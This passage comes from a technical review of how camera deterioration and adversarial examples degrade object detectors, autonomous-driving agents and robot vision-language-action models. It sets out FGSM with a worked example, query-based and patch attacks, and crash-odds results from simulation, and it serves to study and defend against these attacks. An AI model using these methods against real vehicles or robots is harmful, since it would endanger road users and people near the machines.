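They then ran the detector YOLOv8 on 500 pairs of clean and damaged pictures, 100 for each pattern, and treated its detections in the clean pictures as the correct answers. Average recall on the damaged pictures was 0.588. The detector found 1,346 of the 2,295 objects again and reported 193 that had no match in the clean pictures.

The specks lowered this average far more than the solid patterns did, as results from a later test show. In that test, a quality check kept the damaged picture whenever a repair would have lowered recall. Recall after the check was 0.725 for the four solid patterns and 0.608 for all five, so the specks must have averaged 5 × 0.608 − 4 × 0.725, or about 0.14. Since the check could never lower recall, the unrepaired specks can't have scored higher than that, and the unrepaired solid patterns must have averaged between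 0.70 and 0.725. Specks therefore hid at least about 86% of the objects from the detector, while solid blanks hid a little over a quarter. This agrees with van Woerden and colleagues' finding that scattered damage is worse.

Real paint or mud differs from the computer-drawn patterns in texture, edges and transparency. When Choudhry and Das instead used the shapes of 75 real raindrop and windscreen marks, recall was 0.790.

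### REVIVE: the repairs

| Repair | Recall | Precision | SSIM | Time per picture |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.588 | 0.790 | 0.727 | – |
| Copying from an aligned clean picture | 0.967 | 0.978 | 0.988 | 0.8 ms |
| LaMa, a network trained to fill gaps | 0.667 | 0.892 | 0.845 | 170 ms |
| Telea, which extends the surrounding colours | 0.607 | 0.828 | 0.849 | 8 ms |
| Stable Diffusion, an image generator (solid patterns only) | 0.339 | 0.535 | 0.731 | 8,610 ms |
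| Median filter | 0.214 | 0.455 | 0.660 | 0.3 ms |

The paper also gives F1 scores, which combine precision and recall, but several are too high to be consistent with these averages, so precision and recall are safer to rely on.

Copying from a clean picture worked best because the clean picture was the same frame before the researchers damaged it. A car with a dirty lens would never have that frame, so the recall of 0.967 is an upper bound on what repair could achieve. Shifting the clean picture by just 2 pixels lowered recall to 0.802, and shifting it by 20 pixels lowered recall to 0.595, barely better than no repair.

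A moving car soon causes larger shifts than these. At 50 km/h and 30 frames per second, it travels 46 centimetres between frames. With a typical focal length of 1,000 pixels, a parked car 10 metres ahead and 3 metres to the side then moves about 15 pixels in the picture from one frame to the next. Distant objects move much less, so an old frame stays useful for them longer. But dirt covers the same part of every frame, so the last clean frame keeps getting older. In *DriveGuard*, Kyrkou and colleagues recovered blanked regions with the help of the previous frame, which is possible only if that frame shows what the blank hides.

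An image generator can fill a blanked region with content that suits the surroundings, but it can't recover what was there, because scenes with and without a hidden pedestrian can produce identical pictures. Suppose one in 50 such blanks hides a pedestrian. A generator that reproduced these odds perfectly would add a pedestrian to one in 50 gaps, whether or not anyone was there. It would therefore omit 98 percent of the hidden pedestrians and occasionally add one to an empty road.

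Stable Diffusion did even worse than this suggests. Nearly half of the objects the detector found in Stable Diffusion's pictures had no match in the clean ones. Recall fell from at least 0.70 to 0.34, although filling a gap shouldn't affect cars outside it. The generator probably altered other areas too, since it compresses and redraws the whole picture. It also took 8.6 seconds, during which a car at 50 km/h travels about 120 metres.

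REVIVE's standard procedure repairs specks with the median filter and solid patterns with Stable Diffusion. When it passed every repaired picture to the detector, recall dropped to 0.304, about half of what the detector achieved without repair. With the quality check, which accepted only 26 percent of the repairs, recall was 0.608. The check compares each repair with the detector's results on the clean picture, which a car does not have. Choudhry and Das present the check as a guarantee that repair never makes detection worse, and they leave a version that works without the clean picture to future research.

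## How deterioration differs from an adversarial example

An adversarial example can do its damage with a much smaller change than noise, lost rows or a blank, because the attacker uses the perception model to decide how to change each pixel. Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, introduced a simple and widely used way to compute such a change, the fast gradient sign method (FGSM):

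x′ = x + ε × sign(∇ₓJ(θ, x, y))

- x is the clean picture, written as a list of colour values, and x′ is the changed picture.
- y is the correct answer.
- θ stands for the model's weights.
- J is the loss, a number that grows as the model's answer gets worse.
- ∇ₓJ is the gradient, which gives, for each colour value, how fast the loss rises as that value increases.
- sign keeps only the direction, +1 for a positive gradient and −1 for a negative one.
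- ε is the size of the step, the same for every value.

Suppose three colour values are 120, 64 and 200, their gradients are 0.8, −0.003 and 0.1, and ε is 2. FGSM changes the values to 122, 62 and 202. The 64 changes by the full 2 even though it barely affects the loss, because FGSM uses only the sign of each gradient, not its size.

To get a particular wrong answer, the attacker lowers the loss for that answer instead:

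x′ = x − ε × sign(∇ₓJ(θ, x, y_target))

Iterative versions take several smaller steps and compute a new gradient after each.

Tiny changes to the input values work because their effects add up. In a linear model, the output is a weighted sum of n input values. If the weights have an average size of m, FGSM shifts the output by ε × m × n. If the attacker instead randomly adds or subtracts ε for each value with equal probability, the PSNR stays the same but most of the contributions cancel. With weights of similar size, the typical shift is only about ε × m × √n. A colour picture of 224 by 224 pixels has 150,528 values, so taking the signs from the gradient makes a change of the same size about 388 times as effective.

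Neural networks aren't linear, but Goodfellow and colleagues argued that they are close enough for this to work. In their best-known example, changing each value by about one brightness step altered the label that GoogLeNet, an image classifier, gave a photograph. They also trained models to read handwritten digits from pictures with random noise, using the same limit on each pixel as FGSM. These models still misread 86 to 90 percent of FGSM pictures, compared with 89 percent for a model trained without noise. Training on FGSM pictures cut the error rate to 18 percent.

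### Six points of comparison

| Point | Adversarial example | Image deterioration attack |
|---|---|---|
| Model knowledge | The weights, the outputs or a similar model | None |
| Queries | None with the weights, often many without them | None |
| Size and visibility | Can be invisible in a digital picture | Usually visible |
| Control over the error | The attacker can choose the wrong answer | The attacker can only make the answer worse |
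| Transfer to other models | From substantial to none | Not tied to a model, but some models suffer more than others |
| Compression and filtering | Depends on the filter and the task | Filters weaken noise but can't recover what a blank hides |

An attacker without the model's weights can query the model instead. SimBA, one of the methods in *Revisiting Adversarial Perception Attacks and Defense Methods on Autonomous Driving Systems*, tries small changes one at a time and keeps those that lower the model's confidence in the right answer. The attacker therefore has to see the model's confidence after every try.

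Computing an adversarial perturbation also takes time, whereas random noise needs no such calculation. In *Multi-Scenario Simulation of Machine Learning Based Vision Attacks in CARLA*, Huang, Ellis and Belguith (2025) found that even the most efficient attacks they tested would have to run at least 60 times faster to meet a car's limit of 50 milliseconds per frame, which implies about three seconds per frame. FGSM runs the model forwards and backwards only once, so much of the delay may come from the researchers' set-up. CAP-Attack, another method in *Revisiting Adversarial Perception Attacks*, works on live video by adjusting the previous frame's perturbation as the car ahead moves.

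Kyrkou and colleagues distinguish between attacks that hide an object and attacks that make the model report an object of the attacker's choice. A blanked region can hide a chosen pedestrian. Deterioration can also produce false objects, but the attacker can't choose which ones.

An adversarial example computed on one model may not fool another, even a similar one. In Goodfellow and colleagues' digit experiments, examples computed on an ordinary model fooled an adversarially trained model 20 percent of the time, while examples computed on the adversarially trained model fooled the ordinary one 41 percent of the time. Deterioration is not computed on any model, but its effects also vary between models. The black squares that reduced ResNet50's accuracy to chance did far less harm to a small transformer.

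Neither attack is consistently easier to counter by processing the image. In *Revisiting Adversarial Perception Attacks*, a median filter largely restored stop sign detection under Gaussian noise but was less effective against FGSM, where it raised mAP50 from 72.7 to 85.5 percent. For distances up to 20 metres, it reduced the distance error under FGSM only from 18.3 to 17.6 metres. Random resizing and padding reduced that error to 4.6 metres, but under Gaussian noise they increased the error from 0.3 to 4.5 metres.

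Compression can make noise more harmful. Ford, Gilmer and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are a Natural Consequence of Test Error in Noise*, trained an Inception v3 classifier on noisy pictures. It labelled 57 percent of pictures correctly under the strongest Gaussian noise in ImageNet-C, but only 10 percent when the same pictures were saved as JPEG files, though people can hardly see the difference. An Inception v3 trained without noise fell only from 40 to 37 percent on average over the five noise levels, so compression mainly undid the benefit of the noise training.

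### The geometry of random and worst-case changes

A picture with d colour values is a point in a space with d dimensions. The model's decision boundary divides this space into regions with different labels. Suppose the boundary near a picture of a cyclist is flat and lies at distance r from it. The shortest change that alters the label goes straight towards the boundary and has length r. Length here means the square root of the sum of the squared changes to the colour values.

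Gaussian noise of standard deviation σ moves the picture in all d directions at once, but only movement towards the boundary matters. That part of the noise is a single normal random value with standard deviation σ, however many dimensions there are. The noise therefore crosses the boundary with probability

P = Φ(−r/σ)

where Φ(z) is the probability that a standard normal value is below z. The total length of the noise is about σ√d, nearly all of it parallel to the boundary and so without effect.

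A colour picture of 224 by 224 pixels has d = 150,528 values, each from 0 to 1, so √d ≈ 388. If the worst-case change has length r = 1, noise causes errors 1 percent of the time when r/σ = 2.33, which gives σ ≈ 0.43. The length of that noise is 0.43 × 388 ≈ 167, or about 167 times the length of the worst-case change.

| Change | Length | PSNR before clipping | Chance of an error |
|---|---|---|---|
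| Straight towards the boundary | 1 | 52 dB | Certain |
| Noise, σ = 0.1 | 39 | 20 dB | Practically zero |
| Noise, σ = 0.2 | 78 | 14 dB | 1 in 3.5 million |
| Noise, σ = 0.43 | 167 | 7 dB | 1 percent |
| Noise, σ = 1 | 388 | 0 dB | 16 percent |

These odds look too favourable to the model, since 16 dB of noise was enough to hurt a real detector. One likely reason is that r = 1 puts the boundary too far away. If the boundary is at a distance of 0.1, noise at 16 dB crosses it 26 percent of the time. A real model also has many boundaries around each picture, and noise only has to cross one of them.

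Fawzi, Moosavi-Dezfooli and Frossard (2016) proved in *Robustness of classifiers* that, if the boundary is flat or nearly flat, the random change needed to alter a label is about √d times as long as the worst-case change, up to a constant factor. If an attacker can search for the best change, but only within m randomly chosen directions, the factor drops to √(d/m). With m at 1 percent of d, the change has to be only 10 times as long as the worst case, so even a very restricted search removes most of the gap between noise and an adversarial example.

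Ford and colleagues used the same geometry in reverse. If a model makes errors at a rate μ under noise of standard deviation σ, a flat boundary must lie at distance

r = −σ × Φ⁻¹(μ)

For CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs with 3,072 values each, an error rate of 1 percent in noise of σ = 0.1 implies an error at a distance of 0.23 from the original picture, while the noisy pictures are about 5.5 away. The researchers compared this predicted distance with the distance to the nearest error that a gradient search could find in several CIFAR-10 and ImageNet classifiers, and the two were close for most pictures. They concluded that adversarial examples need no special explanation, because they are about as near as the models' errors in noise would suggest.

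### Where real networks depart from the geometry

The evidence for the √d rule is strongest when the attacker can search a little. Fawzi and colleagues checked their formula on two LeNet and two VGG classifiers, and the average ratios were within 10 percent of the prediction. But m was at least 1 percent of d in those measurements, while pure noise corresponds to m = 1. Their proof also allows less curvature in the boundary as m shrinks, and it allows the least for pure noise. Corners where several class boundaries meet can be sharply curved, so the proof has to treat each pair of classes separately.

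*Robustness of classifiers to uniform ℓp and Gaussian noise* (Fawzi and Fawzi, 2018) extended the analysis to sparse, quantisation and correlated noise. Its √d result for linear models assumes that the weights point in a random direction. This assumption poorly describes a blanked region, which removes the pixels that the model needs to recognise an object. The geometry therefore explains why noise is inefficient, but not how much harm a blanked region does.

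Ford and colleagues' formula has exceptions too. Training on adversarial examples pushed the boundary farther away than the formula predicts. On MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, this training even made noise more harmful. The adversarially trained model was 78 percent accurate under Gaussian noise, compared with 97 percent for an ordinary model. With a fifth of the pixels turned black, its accuracy was 28 percent, compared with 81 percent for the ordinary model. The adversarially trained model had apparently learned to round each pixel to black or white, which cancels small changes but not large ones.

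A picture of a panda shows how uneven the boundary can be. Noise at σ = 0.08 caused an ImageNet classifier to label the picture "miniature poodle" 0.1 percent of the time. If the boundary were flat, that rate would put the nearest poodle error at a distance of 0.25. The search found one at 0.19, which is a good match, but it also found an "indri" error at only 0.024. If the boundary near the indri error were flat, the same noise would cross it 38 percent of the time. Either noise caused errors far more often than the poodle rate suggests, or the boundary near the indri error isn't flat.

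Training a model on adversarial examples doesn't make it more robust to every kind of deterioration. Under the strongest loss of contrast, a CIFAR-10 model trained this way was 55 percent accurate, compared with 86 percent for an ordinary model.

### Direct comparisons

Few experiments test both attacks on the same model with the same metric. Kyrkou and colleagues attacked DeepLabV3, a segmentation network they had trained on images from the CARLA simulator, and measured the intersection over union (IoU).

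| Strength ε | Untargeted FGSM | Iterative targeted FGSM |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 53% | 49% |
| 12 | 35% | 18% |

The paper doesn't state the scale of these strengths. If it is 0–255, the PSNR is about 48 dB at strength 1 and at least 27 dB at strength 12. Even the stronger change would then be fairly subtle, yet the network missed vehicles and traffic lights. The paper gives no IoU for clean pictures, so the size of the drop is unknown. The targeted attack was also the only iterative one, which may explain its greater effect. The IoU figures can't be ranked against the noise results, which use pixel accuracy.

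*Revisiting Adversarial Perception Attacks* uses the same scores for noise and adversarial examples, and the ranking depends on the task. For openpilot's distance estimates, the gradient-based attacks did far more harm than noise. Auto-PGD, a stronger method than FGSM that repeats the gradient step and adapts its size, caused the largest average error, 34 metres for cars up to 20 metres ahead. In stop sign detection, noise did slightly more harm than FGSM, and Auto-PGD did less damage than noise, leaving the mAP50 at 95.1 percent. Since Auto-PGD searches for damaging changes and noise is random, this suggests that their strengths weren't comparable or that Auto-PGD was poorly suited to the detector. The paper doesn't report matching the strengths.

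*VLAGuard* (Yin and Zhang, 2026) provides a cleaner comparison, using robots. It tested three vision-language-action models in simulation with either a random patch or an optimised one in the workspace. The random patch is made without reference to the model, so it is plain deterioration. The table gives the average share of tasks that failed.

| Model | No patch | Random patch | Optimised patch |
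|---|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA | 23.2% | 49.5% | 100% |
| OpenVLA-OFT, a fine-tuned version | 3.2% | 19.7% | 97.7% |
| π0 | 14.5% | 19.2% | 62.6% |

The random patch caused about a third as many extra failures as the optimised patch on OpenVLA, a sixth as many on OpenVLA-OFT and a tenth as many on π0. Someone who tested only the optimised patch would attribute all of its extra failures to the optimisation. The attackers had the target models' gradients, so the last column shows what an attacker can do with full knowledge of the model.

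In *Manipulation Facing Threats*, Cheng, Xiao and colleagues (2024) varied how much the attacker knew about a robot model. They computed patches either from the model itself or from the general vision-language model it was built on, and compared these patches with noise and blur.

| Attack | LLaRA, failed tasks | OpenVLA, failed tasks |
|---|---|---|
| None | 14.0% | 40.8% |
| Gaussian noise | 43.8% | 39.2% |
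| Blur | 60.8% | 87.5% |
| Patch from the general model, everyday pictures | 17.4% | 40.8% |
| Patch from the general model, with robot pictures added | 19.3% | 38.3% |
| Patch from the robot model, everyday pictures | 20.5% | – |
| Patch from the robot model, with robot pictures added | 94.5% | 100% |

When the attacker had no access to the robot model, blurring the picture was far more effective than using a patch from a related model. Even LLaRA's own weights were of little use to the attacker without pictures of the robot's tasks. An adversarial example can therefore depend on knowledge of both the model and the setting, which blurring does not require.

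The patch made with the general model and everyday pictures left OpenVLA's average failure rate unchanged, but the rates on individual tasks changed a lot. Failures at picking up a standing can fell from 55 to 5 percent, while failures at one task of moving objects together rose from 10 to 50 percent. The rates are all multiples of 5 percent, which suggests only about 20 attempts per task, so chance may account for part of these changes.

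### Mixed cases

Some attacks start with ordinary deterioration and then use the model's answers to adjust it. *Foolbox* (Rauber, Brendel and Bethge, 2017), a software package for testing robustness, includes Gaussian noise, salt-and-pepper noise, blur and loss of contrast among its adversarial attacks. For each one, it searches for the lowest strength that makes the model err. Such attacks can be usefully classified by what the model's answers determine, which in these examples is the strength of the deterioration.

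| Attack | What the model's answers determine | Closer to |
|---|---|---|
| Noise made stronger until the model errs | The strength | Deterioration |
| Many noise patterns, of which the attacker keeps one that works | The pattern | Adversarial example |
| Noise or a blank placed on a chosen object | Nothing | Deterioration |
| A blank tried in many positions | The position | Adversarial example |
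| Blur with a fixed strength | Nothing | Deterioration |
| Blur whose direction and extent the attacker tunes by queries | The shape of the blur | Adversarial example |

An attacker who varies only the strength of the noise gains little except a less visible attack. Searching for a noise pattern that works is more powerful. If random noise causes an error 1 percent of the time, an attacker who can try 300 patterns has a 95 percent chance of finding one that works. If the noise is weaker and succeeds only once in 3.5 million tries, trying random patterns is hopeless, and the attacker needs a method such as SimBA that builds on partial success.

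The search for blur patterns in *Poltergeist*, the attack on image stabilisers, belongs in the last row. An attacker can run such a search more slowly without gradients, but the result still depends on a particular model.

Fawzi and colleagues built a hybrid of image deterioration and an adversarial example. They chose the words "NIPS", "SPAIN" and "2016", in many sizes and positions, without tailoring them to the model, and used the model only to set how strongly each one appeared. The combined words were invisible in the finished picture, but the classifier labelled it "Pineapple".

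### The dispute over physical adversarial examples

An adversarial example depends on a computed change reaching the model intact. In *NO Need to Worry about Adversarial Examples in Object Detection* (July 2017), Lu, Sibai and colleagues argued that in traffic it usually won't. A car's camera captures a stop sign from many distances and angles, and a pattern that works at one distance may vanish or blur at another. The car would then misread the sign in only a few frames.

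To test this, they computed perturbations for photographs of stop signs, printed the results on A4 paper and photographed them again from 0.5 and 1.5 metres. Under the iterative attack, the detection rate of the detector YOLO was 45 percent of its rate for unaltered signs at 0.5 metres and 96 percent at 1.5 metres. But YOLO found only 28 percent of the unaltered printed signs at 1.5 metres, so the attack had few detections to prevent. FGSM patterns computed on a traffic sign classifier were coarser and did more harm at 1.5 metres than at 0.5, so distance weakens fine patterns but not necessarily all patterns.

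OpenAI responded with a picture of a cat that a classifier mislabelled at many scales, and Evtimov and colleagues used posters and stickers to make stop signs that fooled sign classifiers from a moving car. In October 2017, Lu, Sibai and colleagues ran YOLO and Faster R-CNN on the published pictures and videos of those signs (*Standard detectors aren't (currently) fooled by physical adversarial stop signs*). Both detectors found the altered signs about as well as real ones.

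Lu and colleagues attributed this to the difference between a classifier and a detector. Evtimov and colleagues had cropped each picture to the sign and shrunk it to 32 by 32 pixels, which removes most of the effect of distance and angle. A detector has to find the sign itself, and its boxes are never exact, so the pattern shifts inside the box. Lu and colleagues claimed only that nobody had shown that a detector could be fooled, not that it was impossible.

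Two months later, three of the same researchers, Lu, Sibai and Fabry (2017), showed it themselves. Their patterns in *Adversarial Examples that Fool Detectors* fooled both YOLO and Faster R-CNN, including on physical objects. The patterns needed large perturbations, so they lost much of the invisibility that distinguishes a digital adversarial example from visible deterioration such as a smear of mud. In 2020, Kyrkou and colleagues listed printed pictures, 3D-printed objects, glasses and stop sign stickers that had fooled networks in the physical world.

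Attackers now make a patch work across changing views by optimising it over many random views at once, a method called expectation over transformation. Yin and Zhang varied the rotation by up to 30 degrees either way and the size from 0.85 to 1.15 times the original. They then tested printed patches in 2,000 trials with a real robot arm, including trials without a patch and trials of two defences. Without a defence, the robot completed only 23 percent of its tasks under attack. This shows that physical adversarial examples can work, at least for an attacker who has the model's weights. The trials with the real arm didn't include a random patch, so they don't show how much of the damage came from the optimisation and how much from a conspicuous object on the table.

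An adversarial example is also harder to make work on a road than on a tabletop, because a stop sign grows fivefold in the picture as the camera approaches from 50 metres to 10. That is far beyond the range of sizes in Yin and Zhang's calculation.

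## How the kinds of damage compare, and what happens to the driving

Separate experiments can't show whether noise is worse than dirt, because each used its own models, pictures and scores. Ceccarelli and Secci made the broadest comparison. They applied 15 types of camera fault to the same street pictures, then added some of the faults to the camera of a simulated car. Engineers normally rank faults by both likelihood and severity, but the researchers found no credible data on likelihood, so their results cover only severity.

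### 130 settings and six detectors

The researchers wrote software that simulates the 15 faults at 130 settings, including 36 patterns of dirt and 25 levels of blur. They then ran six detectors on damaged pictures from KITTI and calculated the AP for cars, counting a detection as correct only if its box overlapped the real car with an IoU of at least 0.7. The table shows the results for the four detectors that use a single camera.

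| Damage | Settings | AP of the four single-camera detectors |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 86–89% |
| Dead pixels, thin black lines, banding | 8 | At most about 4 points lower |
| Dirt on the lens | 36 | 84–88% on average, 74–78% at worst |
| Scratched or broken lens | 16 | 82–87% on average, 60–72% at worst |
| Rain on the lens | 5 | 67–74% on average, 21–41% at worst |
| Lens flare | 1 | 27 to 32 points lower |
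| Blur over 10 by 10 pixels | 1 of 25 | Below 60% |
| Colour fringes | 4 | 23–56% at the mildest setting, 1–14% at the strongest |
| Missing colour filter | 1 | Below 10% |

Ice, extreme brightness and strong noise also did severe harm. Dead pixels did little harm, probably because even 500 of them cover only about 0.1 percent of a KITTI image and leave the cars visible. Faults that changed the colour, brightness or sharpness of the whole frame affected every car in it.

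The averages matter less for attacks than for accidental damage. With rain on the lens, the AP of the detector based on ResNet50 ranged from 21 to 87 percent, depending on the pattern of drops. Weather produces a mix of these patterns, but an attacker who controls the picture can keep using the worst one.

The table also doesn't rank the kinds of damage at equal strength, because the researchers didn't match the settings by area or by PSNR. For noise, even the absolute strength is unclear, because no scale is given for the standard deviation. It runs from 0.2 ("very low noise") to 5 ("excessive disturbance"), and neither a 0–255 nor a 0–1 scale fits both descriptions. On the 0–255 scale, a standard deviation of 5 gives a PSNR of 34 dB, which is barely visible, while on the 0–1 scale, 0.2 already gives 14 dB, which is strong noise.

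The heavy losses from colour errors may partly reflect these detectors' training. Ceccarelli and Secci point out that none of the six had trained on pictures with altered colours, which fits the suggestion that such training helps some newer detectors cope with colour strips.

The other two detectors, DSGN and Disp R-CNN, use a pair of cameras. The researchers damaged the pictures from only one camera in each pair. The intact camera helped against flare, where the detectors lost at most 13 points, but not against extreme brightness or blur.

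Colour fringes were especially misleading. A lens bends each colour slightly differently, and the fringes appear when the camera's processor fails to correct this. At the mildest setting, Disp R-CNN still found most of the cars but put them in the wrong places. Its AP for boxes in the picture fell only from 90 to 80 percent, but its AP for the cars' positions in space fell from 58 to 2 percent.

A stereo detector works out distance from how far an object shifts between the two pictures, so a small error in the shift can become a large error in distance. If the cameras are 0.5 metres apart and have a focal length of 700 pixels, a car 35 metres away shifts by 0.5 × 700 / 35 = 10 pixels. If the detector measures 8 pixels instead, it places the car almost 44 metres away. A driving system that relied on this estimate would brake too late, even if the detector had drawn a perfect box around the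 car in the image.

### 2,700 simulated drives

Ceccarelli and Secci also tested 17 of the settings in the CARLA driving simulator. The driving agent, a neural network from 2019, received only the front camera's picture and the car's speed. It marked five points in each picture for the car to pass through, and a simple controller turned these into steering, throttle and braking.

In each drive, the car had to follow a straight road, make one turn, or follow a longer route with several turns. The town contained 50 other vehicles and 30 pedestrians. A drive failed if the car hit something or took too long. The researchers ran 150 drives with clean pictures and 150 with each of the 17 fault settings, with the fault present throughout. The 2,700 drives amounted to about 80 hours of simulated driving.

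With clean pictures, the car had four collisions in 150 drives. It had five with a single dead pixel and six with banding. These differences are small enough to be due to chance. The car also drove well with a thin vertical line or 200 dead pixels in the picture, although the researchers cite the collisions in the 200-pixel drives as evidence that small visual changes can affect driving.

The worst results came from a black picture, blur, noise, condensation and a broken lens. The agent's developers had trained it on blurred and noisy pictures, but this didn't protect it at these strengths. The broken lens result is surprising because most scratch patterns had done little harm to the detectors. But the drives used only one such pattern, so they don't show that scratches are generally worse for driving than for detection.

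Most collisions happened in turns. The agent could usually still avoid a vehicle directly ahead, and the researchers think the damaged pictures showed enough to detect that vehicle but not enough to plan a curved path. Failing to steer also has no effect on a straight road but takes a car off its path in a turn. A car that goes straight for 5 metres instead of following a curve with a radius of 10 metres ends up √(10² + 5²) − 10, or about 1.2 metres, outside its path. At 18 km/h this takes one second.

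This also explains why some drives succeeded with a black picture. The agent kept going straight, which was enough to reach the destination on a straight road with nothing in the way. Success on that road therefore doesn't show that the agent could see anything. Measuring how much useful information remains in a damaged picture would require comparing the results with those of a blind car on the same road.

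Collision counts can understate how often a fault makes the car fail. In some drives the car stopped for another vehicle and never moved again. These drives counted as failures but not as collisions, so ranking the faults by collisions gave a different order from ranking them by successful drives. A stopped car would satisfy an attacker who wanted to block a road, but not one who wanted a crash.

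The detectors and the agent are now several generations old, so their scores can't be applied to current cars. The researchers also simulated accidental damage, scattering dead pixels at random and laying ready-made images of dirt over the pictures without aiming at particular cars. They found that a few random dead pixels do little harm, but they didn't test whether the same number of deliberately chosen pixels would do more.

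### Salt-and-pepper noise at 80 percent

*Cyberattack Resilience of Autonomous Vehicle Sensor Systems* (2025) tested much heavier noise in CARLA. The researchers intercepted the camera pictures on their way to the NEAT driving agent and turned 80 percent of the pixels black or white, which gives a PSNR of 7 dB on a mid-grey picture. This is an extreme test, since Google's image service had lost all its original labels at an average of about 14 percent noise in 2017.

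In two of the drives the paper describes, the car reached its destination, but in one it wove across lanes before correcting its course, and in the other it left its route for a while. In a third, the agent alternated between accelerating and braking fully, and the car crashed into a fence. In a fourth, the car hit a traffic light during the first attack, returned to its route and crashed again during a later attack, even though the defences were on.

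The defence against noise was an adaptive median filter. It replaced each black or white pixel with a median from the surrounding pixels, using a 3 by 3 window that could grow to 7 by 7 pixels if necessary. At 80 percent noise, a damaged pixel has on average only 1.6 intact neighbours out of eight, and 17 percent of damaged pixels have none, so the filter must often use values from farther away. This can erase thin lane markings or distant traffic lights.

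After filtering, the car still drifted from its route by 30 to 45 percent, a range that also covers attacks on the depth sensor, so the filter failed to restore normal driving. The paper measures the distance from the planned route but doesn't define what the percentage is a share of, so we can't tell how many metres the car was off course.

The researchers also trained an anomaly detector, EfficientAD, on normal pictures. One of its two networks learns to imitate the other's internal features. The imitation is less accurate on unusual pictures, so the mismatch serves as an anomaly score. In one drive, the mean score was 0.00 for normal pictures, 0.39 for noisy ones and 0.38 for noisy ones after filtering. The filter barely lowered the score, which fits the continued drift.

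The paper reports more than 95 percent detection accuracy and a false alarm rate below 5 percent. But noise this dense is easy to detect, since a program could just count the black and white pixels. The detector didn't make the car safer in these tests. The paper only proposes switching off the affected sensor or handing control to a person after an alarm.

The study ran more than 160 drives with seven kinds of attack, all on one agent. It reports crashes "in some episodes" but gives no crash rate for camera noise, and readers can't tell how typical the four drives it describes are. Those drives show that extreme noise can cause a crash and that this filter can fail to prevent one, but not how likely a crash is or how much noise it takes to cause one.

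### From a bad frame to a bad manoeuvre

A single bad frame rarely causes an accident. At 50 km/h, a car that processes ten frames a second travels 1.4 metres between them. If one damaged frame makes the car steer 2 degrees off course, it moves about 5 centimetres sideways before the next frame allows a correction. If the error lasts two seconds, the car moves almost a metre sideways and crosses the lane line, because a car 1.8 metres wide in the middle of a 3.5-metre lane has only 0.85 metres on each side.

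Liu, Guo and colleagues (2026) note in *Security of Foundation-Model-Powered Embodied Agents* that a small mistake in one step can change the next observation and grow over time. For example, if a car has drifted towards the kerb, its camera views the road from an unusual angle, which may make the next steering error larger. Tests on separate pictures don't measure this effect because the model's output never changes the next picture.

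Tracking software can bridge short gaps in detection by using a pedestrian's earlier positions to predict the next one. Suppose noise hides a pedestrian in half of all frames, independently each time, and the tracker drops the pedestrian after five misses in a row. The chance that any particular five frames all miss the pedestrian is 0.5⁵, or about 3 percent. With mud on the lens, the misses aren't independent, because the mud covers the same area in every frame. If it hides the pedestrian from the start, the tracker has no earlier positions to predict from.

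The kind of mistake also matters. *Injecting Hallucinations in Autonomous Vehicles* (Nascimento, Shimanuki et al., 2026) altered the list of vehicles that a simulated car received from its perception system, rather than the camera images. The car had to find a gap in traffic and cross an intersection without traffic lights. The study ran 18,356 simulations, about half of them with an injected error, and compared how much each kind of error raised the odds of a collision.

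| Error in the list of vehicles | Odds of a collision, compared with no injected error |
|---|---|
| One vehicle missing | 5.2 times |
| All vehicles in a blind region missing | 4.9 times |
| Vehicles in the wrong direction | 2.5 times |
| A vehicle that doesn't exist | 2.2 times |
| Information delayed by about 0.3 or 0.6 seconds | 1.8 times |
| Vehicles at the wrong distance | 1.5 times, not statistically significant |

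Without an injected error, about one crossing in 100 ended in a collision, so a fivefold increase in the odds means roughly five or six in 100. Hiding a vehicle was more dangerous than adding a false one, probably because a false vehicle often makes the car wait. The result for delays also applies to defences, since a program that takes half a second to repair each picture introduces a dangerous delay.

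These ratios probably understate the danger of an error that actually occurs. In half of the test conditions, each run had a 1 to 50 percent chance of receiving a lasting error, decided once at the start. Most of those runs therefore had no error, but the analysis still counted them as runs with one. The car's controller was also deliberately simple, so the ratios are best used to compare errors at this type of intersection.

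### When radar doesn't help

A second type of sensor should limit the harm, because dirt on a camera lens doesn't affect radar. *Adversarial Robustness of Camera-Radar Sensor Fusion for Autonomous Driving* (Zhou, Wu and colleagues, 2026) tests this with five models that combine camera and radar data. Two detect objects in three dimensions and three estimate distances. The researchers took recorded drives from the nuScenes dataset and damaged the front camera's pictures in eight ways, including several kinds of blur and the distortion from an extra lens in front of the camera. They left the radar data intact.

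The table shows four of the models at the strongest settings. A higher score is better for the detectors, and a lower error is better for the distance models.

| Model and measure | Clean | Gaussian blur | Vertical motion blur | Extra lens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CRN, mAP | 0.473 | 0.353 | 0.354 | 0.366 |
| RADIANT, mAP | 0.363 | 0.272 | 0.272 | 0.270 |
| Cam&mmWave, mean distance error | 2.0 m | 10.5 m | 10.4 m | 7.7 m |
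| DORN, mean distance error | 2.4 m | 4.7 m | 10.3 m | 4.2 m |

The detectors lost about a quarter of their mAP, and nearly every strong attack reduced it to the same level. This is probably because nuScenes cars have six cameras and the standard score covers the whole area around the car. If Zhou and colleagues used that score, the remaining three quarters may come mostly from the five undamaged cameras. A 25 percent loss could then mean that the detector found almost nothing in front of the car, where detection matters most when the car is moving.

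In distance estimation, the choice of model can matter as much as the damage. The mildest vertical blur raised the error of Cam&mmWave, the most sensitive model, by 251 percent, which is the figure the paper emphasises. Under the same blur, DORN's error roughly doubled, and that of the fifth model, RC-PDA, rose by less than half.

Attacks on the radar did far less harm. Removing 70 percent of the radar points lowered the mAP of both detectors by about 3 percent. The models seem robust to this loss because they make little use of the radar. Zhou and colleagues explain that such models commonly look for objects in the camera picture first and then keep only the radar points that match one of them. If blur hides a car from the camera, the radar may still detect it, but the software can discard the measurement because it matches no object found in the picture.

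In the tests by Kumar and colleagues, soiled cameras only slightly reduced the performance of a camera-lidar system, because it relied mainly on the lidar. A second sensor helps if the software can act on its measurements when the camera sees nothing. A radar that can trigger emergency braking on its own would meet this condition, but Zhou and colleagues tested models without such a system. They also didn't connect the models to a moving car, so their results show wrong distances and missing objects, but not how these errors would affect the driving.

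### Robots that act directly on pictures

Vision-language-action models have fewer opportunities to catch an error, because they often move a robot without first producing a list of objects that a tracker could check. Some also plan several movements at once. *Vision-Language-Action Safety* (Li, Yin and colleagues, 2026) explains that this makes the motion smoother but means the robot replans less often. If a robot carries out ten movements a second and plans eight from each picture, one bad picture can determine its movements for 0.8 seconds.

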